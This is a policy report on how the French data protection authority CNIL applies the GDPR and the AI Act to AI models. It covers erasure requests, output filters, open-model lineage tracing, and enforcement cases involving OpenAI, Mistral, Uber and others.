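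Searching a model is harder, because training spreads the influence of each record over many parameters. The CNIL accepts that developers generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about someone. It recommends that they first look for the person in the training set, if they still have it, and then check whether the model reproduces what they found. Developers of generative models should prepare a list of prompts for this, and can also ask the person which prompts revealed the data. If the search finds data, the developer must confirm this to the person and provide the result, for instance as sample outputs. If it finds nothing but the model may still have memorised some, the CNIL recommends telling the person so.

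The CNIL also suggests using membership inference attacks to find out whether a model has learned about someone. Their value as proof is disputed, for example in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024), which the EDPB cites. One difficulty is that a model can be just as confident about a text it never encountered if the training set contained similar ones.

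### Retraining, filters and refusals

If a developer still has the training data, the CNIL's default remedy is to correct or delete the person's data there and retrain the model. The developer can handle many requests in one retraining. It normally has one month to respond, and can extend this to three if the requests are complex or numerous. It must then supply the retrained model to its users and, if necessary, require them by contract to use the latest version.

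The CNIL does not require developers that cannot identify people to keep their training data to handle future requests. Deleting the data protects people against theft, but also removes the most effective way to get their data out of the model.

If retraining is disproportionate, or will take too long, the developer can filter the system's outputs instead, provided the filter is effective and users cannot bypass it. The CNIL prefers a general filter that detects personal data and replaces them with pseudonyms. A blacklist of people who have objected is a fallback, because gaps in a model's answers could reveal who is on the list.

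The CNIL acknowledges the main objection to filters, which is that they hide personal data without erasing them. Anyone who defeats the filter or obtains the model can still look for the data in its parameters. A filter can be an acceptable compromise for a chatbot that runs only on the company's servers, since most of the harm comes from what users see. But a person who asked for erasure has not received it, and depends on the company to maintain the filter for as long as it uses the model.

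Machine unlearning, which aims to remove the effect of particular records without retraining the whole model, might eventually offer a better remedy. The CNIL calls the advances promising but still names retraining and filters as the two main techniques.

The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025) says that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty may justify refusing a request. The developer has to weigh these against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause. In one example, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model trained on public sources, and the developer can in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must in principle find a solution, even though the person did not object before training. The CNIL expects developers to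 grant some requests that are impossible today once the techniques improve.

### A false statement about a named person

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that an accountant in Lille has been convicted of fraud. The model may have memorised a false article, or it may have generated the claim from patterns in other people's data, which is commonly called a hallucination. The claim may also come from outside the model, because many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches the web or a database and passes what it finds to the model.

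Who must act depends on where the claim came from, as *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, a commentary from AI-Regulation.com, also emphasises. If it came from an attached database, whoever added the database, which may be the chatbot's supplier or a business customer, is responsible and can correct the entry. If it came from the model, the accountant has to contact the model's provider. The provider can often identify the source by repeating the question with search switched off, but the accountant sees only a chat window and may well write to the wrong company.

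The CNIL says a false accusation of crime is one of the harms that can justify an objection, so the provider would have difficulty refusing because of cost. But retraining might not help, because if the model hallucinated the conviction, the training set contains no false record to delete and the retrained model could make the same mistake. A filter on statements linking the accountant to crime is probably the best available remedy, despite its weaknesses.

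### An open model with many descendants

Suppose a company has published a language model for anyone to download, and the model has memorised a woman's home address. Other developers have already made new models from it. The CNIL's notice describes four common ways of doing this: fine-tuning the model on new data, attaching a small adapter that changes its behaviour with little computation, reducing the precision of its parameters to save memory (quantisation), or merging it with another model, for example by averaging some of their layers.

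The woman asks the original company to erase her address. The company can retrain its model, publish the new version and encourage people to delete the old one. It must also notify those it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and its licence can require them to pass corrections on. But it has no technical means of recalling the copies. A filter would be almost useless because it is part of the company's own system, and anyone who downloads the model can run the model without it.

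Developers who use a derived model that still contains a person's address have their own duties under the GDPR, but the person must first find those developers. Searching manually is hopeless because there are so many models. Hugging Face, the largest platform for open models, listed about two million in September 2025.

The CNIL built Genmod, which traces the family tree of open models, so that someone who finds her data in one model can look for related models and then contact their publishers. The CNIL's AI service developed the tool with LINC and released it in December 2025. In August 2026 the CNIL released a faster version with automatic data updates and an English interface.

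Genmod shows how models are related but not what they contain. Fine-tuning or merging may have weakened the memorization of the address or left it intact, so she or the publisher would still have to test each descendant. A family tree of published models also can't include the copies that companies run privately. The CNIL describes Genmod as a demonstrator and says it wants to study how people could exercise their rights in open-source AI. Its promised recommendations on open source are meant to settle what obligations each developer in the chain has to her.

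## Supervision of AI providers and the CNIL's powers in Europe

If a developer refuses someone's request, that person can complain to the CNIL, which can investigate the company and fine it. The CNIL has received complaints about chatbots since 2023, but by early December 2026 it had announced no sanction against a provider of generative AI. This is partly because authorities in other countries supervise most of the large providers.

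### The complaints about ChatGPT and Le Chat

On 13 April 2023 the CNIL announced a procedure on five complaints about ChatGPT. *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (Blocman, 2023) reports that one came from Eric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, who alleged breaches of the GDPR. Two weeks earlier, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, opposed blocking the chatbot and preferred to regulate it. The EDPB set up a task force so that national authorities could share information on their cases.

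Vallet (2023), who works at the CNIL, said in a June 2023 presentation that the procedure was under way. No outcome has been made public for any of the five complaints. In February 2024, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was recognised as its EU establishment, and the CNIL may then have passed the complaints to Ireland, as several other authorities did with their own files.

In February 2025 a lawyer complained to the CNIL about Mistral AI, the Paris company that makes the chatbot Le Chat. The lawyer alleged that Mistral trained its models on free users' conversations and let only paying customers opt out. The French news site *L'Informé* first reported the complaint. Mistral replied that users had always been able to opt out, according to *Mistral AI Faces Lawsuit Over Personal Data Breach*, a summary of that report.

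The privacy policy that Mistral AI had in force on 6 February 2025 lists training general-purpose models among its purposes. This shows that Mistral disclosed the training, but it does not establish that free users could refuse it. A later version, quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, lets users opt out of training on their conversations and excludes the enterprise version of Le Chat from that training. If there was a problem, Mistral may therefore have fixed it.

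No outcome of this complaint is public either. The CNIL tells complainants the result but does not usually publish it, so it may have closed the case without an announcement.

#### The guide to opting out

In October 2025 the CNIL published a guide for people who do not want AI companies to train on their conversations and other data. It gives instructions for ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta's services, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat, Claude and LinkedIn, according to the University of Lausanne's page *Artificial Intelligence and privacy*. ChatGPT users, for example, have to switch off the setting "Improve the model for everyone". Gemini users have to turn off their activity record, and may lose their conversation history by doing so. Meta has an objection form that even people without an account can fill in.

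The guide is useful because users can follow it immediately, even for services run by companies that the CNIL cannot fine. But they have to repeat the process for each service, and changing a setting does not remove what a model has already memorised. The CNIL also does not say in the guide whether the companies' practices comply with the GDPR, which is the question raised in the complaint about Le Chat.

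### How the one-stop shop works

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one authority, in the country where it has its main EU establishment. The CNIL explains in its annual report how this one-stop shop handles complaints:

1. The authority that receives a complaint contacts the company and tries to find a solution.
2. If that fails, it sends the complaint to the lead authority, in the country of the company's main establishment.
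3. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
4. If they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute, and its decision binds the lead authority.

A French complaint about ChatGPT goes to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead authority for Google and Meta as well. The CNIL can object to a draft decision and take the dispute to the EDPB, but it cannot normally impose its own fine. It can act alone if a case affects only people in France or concerns only a French establishment. It can also take provisional measures in an emergency, and it may be able to act if the lead authority declines the case.

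The CNIL is the lead authority for Mistral, so it would handle a German complaint about Le Chat. It has to consult its counterparts, but it runs the investigation and adopts the decision. In 2025 it sent them nearly eighty decisions in its own cases, and passed on more than 230 complaints for other authorities to handle as lead.

A complaint can take over a year and a half to go through this process. One person complained to the Dutch authority about OpenAI's Irish company on 4 October 2023. The Dutch authority transferred the complaint six months later, and the Data Protection Commission (2025) issued its decision on 9 May 2025, under the EDPB's guidelines on amicable settlements. A settlement can give a complainant what they wanted, but it does not determine whether the company broke the law, so it does little to help others with the same problem.

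A new EU regulation will change the procedure for cross-border complaints from April 2027, including the role of complainants. The lead authority will still depend on where the company has its main establishment.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has sometimes acted quickly. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and a better way to object. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The CNIL did not lead either intervention, but French users benefited from both.

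### Italy's fine on OpenAI

The Garante went further than any other European authority. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had started training without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly and had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to notify the Garante of a data breach in March 2023.

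The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It ruled only on whether the Garante had the power to decide the case and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so at first every national authority could act. Italy's Garante opened its sanction procedure in January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland's DPC informed OpenAI that it recognised the Irish subsidiary as an establishment under the GDPR. The Garante referred the violations it considered ongoing to the DPC and kept those it considered complete, such as the failure to report the data breach.

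The court rejected this division. It held that an authority can lose jurisdiction over a case to a new lead authority at any time before its final decision, whether or not the breach is over. Otherwise, it reasoned, an authority would have to analyse the breach before it knew whether it had the power to do so. The court relied on a 2019 opinion that the EDPB had issued at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. It also noted that other authorities, which it did not name, had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

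The ruling does not bind French courts. But if the CNIL had fined OpenAI after February 2024, it would have faced the same objection, based on an opinion the CNIL had requested.

The legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling could leave OpenAI's conduct at launch beyond the reach of any authority. The DPC's power as lead authority comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, and they doubt that this power covers breaches that ended before the establishment existed. About a dozen European authorities are investigating their other example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set up an EU subsidiary just before one of these authorities imposed a fine, then under the court's reasoning that fine would be invalid and the other cases would end. The CNIL has published no decision on DeepSeek.

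This is a serious gap if Christakis and Monga are right about the DPC. But the Rome court did not decide what the DPC can do about earlier breaches, and another court could hold that the DPC takes over the whole case. Christakis and Monga want the EU Court of Justice to settle the question. PPC Land (2026) reported in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

### What the CNIL does enforce

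Two fines over trackers, €325 million for Google and €150 million for Shein, made up all but about €12 million of the €486.8 million in fines the CNIL issued in 2025. Both companies run their European business from Ireland, but the CNIL could fine them because the French rules on trackers implement a separate EU directive that the one-stop shop does not cover. The CNIL's largest fines are therefore weak evidence of what it could do to the same companies over AI training.

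Most of the CNIL's sanctions are small. In 2025, it imposed 67 of its 83 sanctions under a simplified procedure, which is for cases without particular difficulty and has a maximum fine of €20,000. Nearly 30% of the sanctions related to cybersecurity. The CNIL also chooses priority themes for its inspections each year. The four for 2025 were mobile apps, the cybersecurity of local authorities, prison records and the right to erasure. These themes, which did not include AI, accounted for about 30% of its 323 inspections.

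The CNIL's announcements in 2026 follow a similar pattern. It reported 38 new simplified sanctions since June, and its *Cybersécurité des collectivités territoriales* covers ten sanctions against local authorities. One of the simplified sanctions may have involved a company that offers a chatbot, but a dispute about the legality of training would be far too complex for the simplified procedure.

#### The cameras in Nice

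The CNIL has more power over AI that a French public body uses in France. Nice installed software that analysed images from surveillance cameras at school entrances to detect illegally parked vehicles. On 15 May 2025 the CNIL found this illegal, and the city challenged the decision.

The Conseil d'État rejected the challenge on 30 January 2026. It held that French law allows cities to film public streets but not to analyse all the images automatically. It was therefore enough that no law authorised this use, and the CNIL did not have to show that the software was inaccurate or had harmed anyone. This argument is effective against public bodies, which need a legal basis for such surveillance, but it would not stop a private company from training a chatbot, because the CNIL accepts that legitimate interest can be a valid basis for that.

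#### The Uber decision

On 24 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined two Uber companies €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about individual drivers. The fine is about 1.7 times the total of the CNIL's fines in 2025. Uber's European company is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the case and the CNIL cooperated.

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*. Among other things, the drivers objected to automated decisions that disconnected them from the platform, temporarily or permanently. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

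The decision is strong evidence that a French complaint can lead to a very large fine under the one-stop shop, but it took six years. It also concerned software that made decisions about identified workers, so it does not settle any questions about generative AI.

### The CNIL's roles under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems as products, whether or not they involve personal data, and imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. In the CNIL's annual report, its president, Marie-Laure Denis, describes four roles for the authority in regulating AI:

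- It remains the data protection authority for algorithms that use personal data.
- It will check that nobody uses the AI systems that the AI Act prohibits.
- It will raise the alarm about threats to fundamental rights.
- It will act as market surveillance authority for many high-risk systems, including in biometrics, employment, migration and law enforcement.

The CNIL is France's data protection authority under the GDPR. In 2025, France also designated it as a fundamental-rights authority. This second role allows it to examine high-risk systems and alert other regulators, but not to order a product off the market.

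The government intends to give the CNIL the other two roles if Parliament approves. Parliament was still examining the bill in May 2026, when the annual report came out. There is no confirmation that the bill had passed by early December, so these powers should still be considered planned.

If Parliament approves the plan, the CNIL will share the supervision of AI with the consumer protection and competition directorate (DGCCRF) and the media regulator, Arcom. Denis writes that market surveillance is a different kind of work for the CNIL, which will have to check products as well as how organisations handle data. The CNIL set up an internal working group in 2025 to prepare, but its AI service has six people, which is very few for the task.

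The new powers would also do little to resolve the complaints against ChatGPT, because under the AI Act the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The CNIL would mostly deal with specific uses, such as a recruitment tool built on one of these models.

In May 2026, EU negotiators reached a political deal to amend how parts of the AI Act apply, especially to industrial AI, according to that month's issue of DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights*.

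#### Fitting the AI Act and the GDPR together

The AI Act and the GDPR need coordinating because both can apply to the same product, such as a recruitment tool. The AI Act requires the tool's maker to manage risks and document how it works. Under the GDPR, the employer needs a legal basis for using candidates' data and must limit fully automated rejections. Some duties overlap, and a product that complies with one law can still violate the other.

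The EDPB is working on guidelines about this, and the CNIL (2025) says it is actively helping to draft them, as well as the guidelines on scraping. It has also contributed to the European Commission's codes of practice under the AI Act. Thomas Dautieu, the CNIL's director of legal support, argues that having one authority apply both laws would make regulation more consistent for companies and the public. This is plausible for the systems that the CNIL would supervise under both laws, but other regulators would supervise the rest.

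#### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus is a package of proposals from the European Commission to simplify EU digital law. According to PPC Land, the Commission proposed new provisions on legitimate interest for AI training and a new definition of personal data. The definition matters more for the CNIL's work, because a narrower one could put some datasets and models outside the GDPR. However, the March 2026 issue of DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* describes a version that leaves the current definition unchanged, so the new one may not be adopted.

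The CNIL does not appear to have published its own position on these AI provisions. Its existing guidance gives it little reason to want a new rule on legitimate interest, since it already accepts that developers can train on that basis if they meet its conditions. Removing the balancing test would be a major change, because most of the safeguards the CNIL recommends depend on it.

### Guidance and its critics

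Dautieu argues for guidance, saying the CNIL has to anticipate new technology and keep talking frankly with the people who develop and deploy it. In February 2025, the CNIL argued that concrete recommendations show that the GDPR is compatible with innovative AI. Guidance can also reach thousands of companies before they train a model, while a few hundred inspections a year reach very few of them, often after the model is finished.

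The CNIL's record on cookies supports this approach. It published guidelines and recommendations in 2020, and in 2025 it sanctioned 21 organisations over trackers. It insisted that these organisations could not have been unaware of the rules, which partly explains the size of the fines on Google and Shein. Victor Nicolle, the CNIL's director of inspections and sanctions, says websites now break fewer of the basic rules. But the improvement came from guidance and sanctions together, so it is weak evidence that guidance alone would work for AI.

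Critics say people remain unprotected without enforcement. Cross-Border Data Forum says regulators have issued many guidance documents on AI training but almost no formal decisions, and that this gap is widening. It acknowledges that regulators have changed companies' behaviour without fines, but argues that only formal enforcement sets a precedent and shows the rest of the market what the rules are. Christakis and Monga worry about breaches that no authority may be able to punish.

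The privacy organisation noyb blames Ireland in particular. It says the DPC has not in practice enforced the GDPR against large American technology companies, and that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it announced, as PPC Land reports. The collection rate exaggerates the problem, because companies are still challenging billions of euros of these fines in court. But if noyb is right about the DPC, the CNIL's guidance is a poor substitute for Irish enforcement, since the CNIL cannot enforce it against most of the chatbots people in France use.

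The CNIL is the lead authority for Mistral, so it cannot explain the lack of a public decision on the company in the same way. Twenty-two months after the complaint about Le Chat, other French developers still don't know whether the CNIL found anything wrong. A published decision, even one in Mistral's favour, would show them what kind of opt-out the CNIL accepts.
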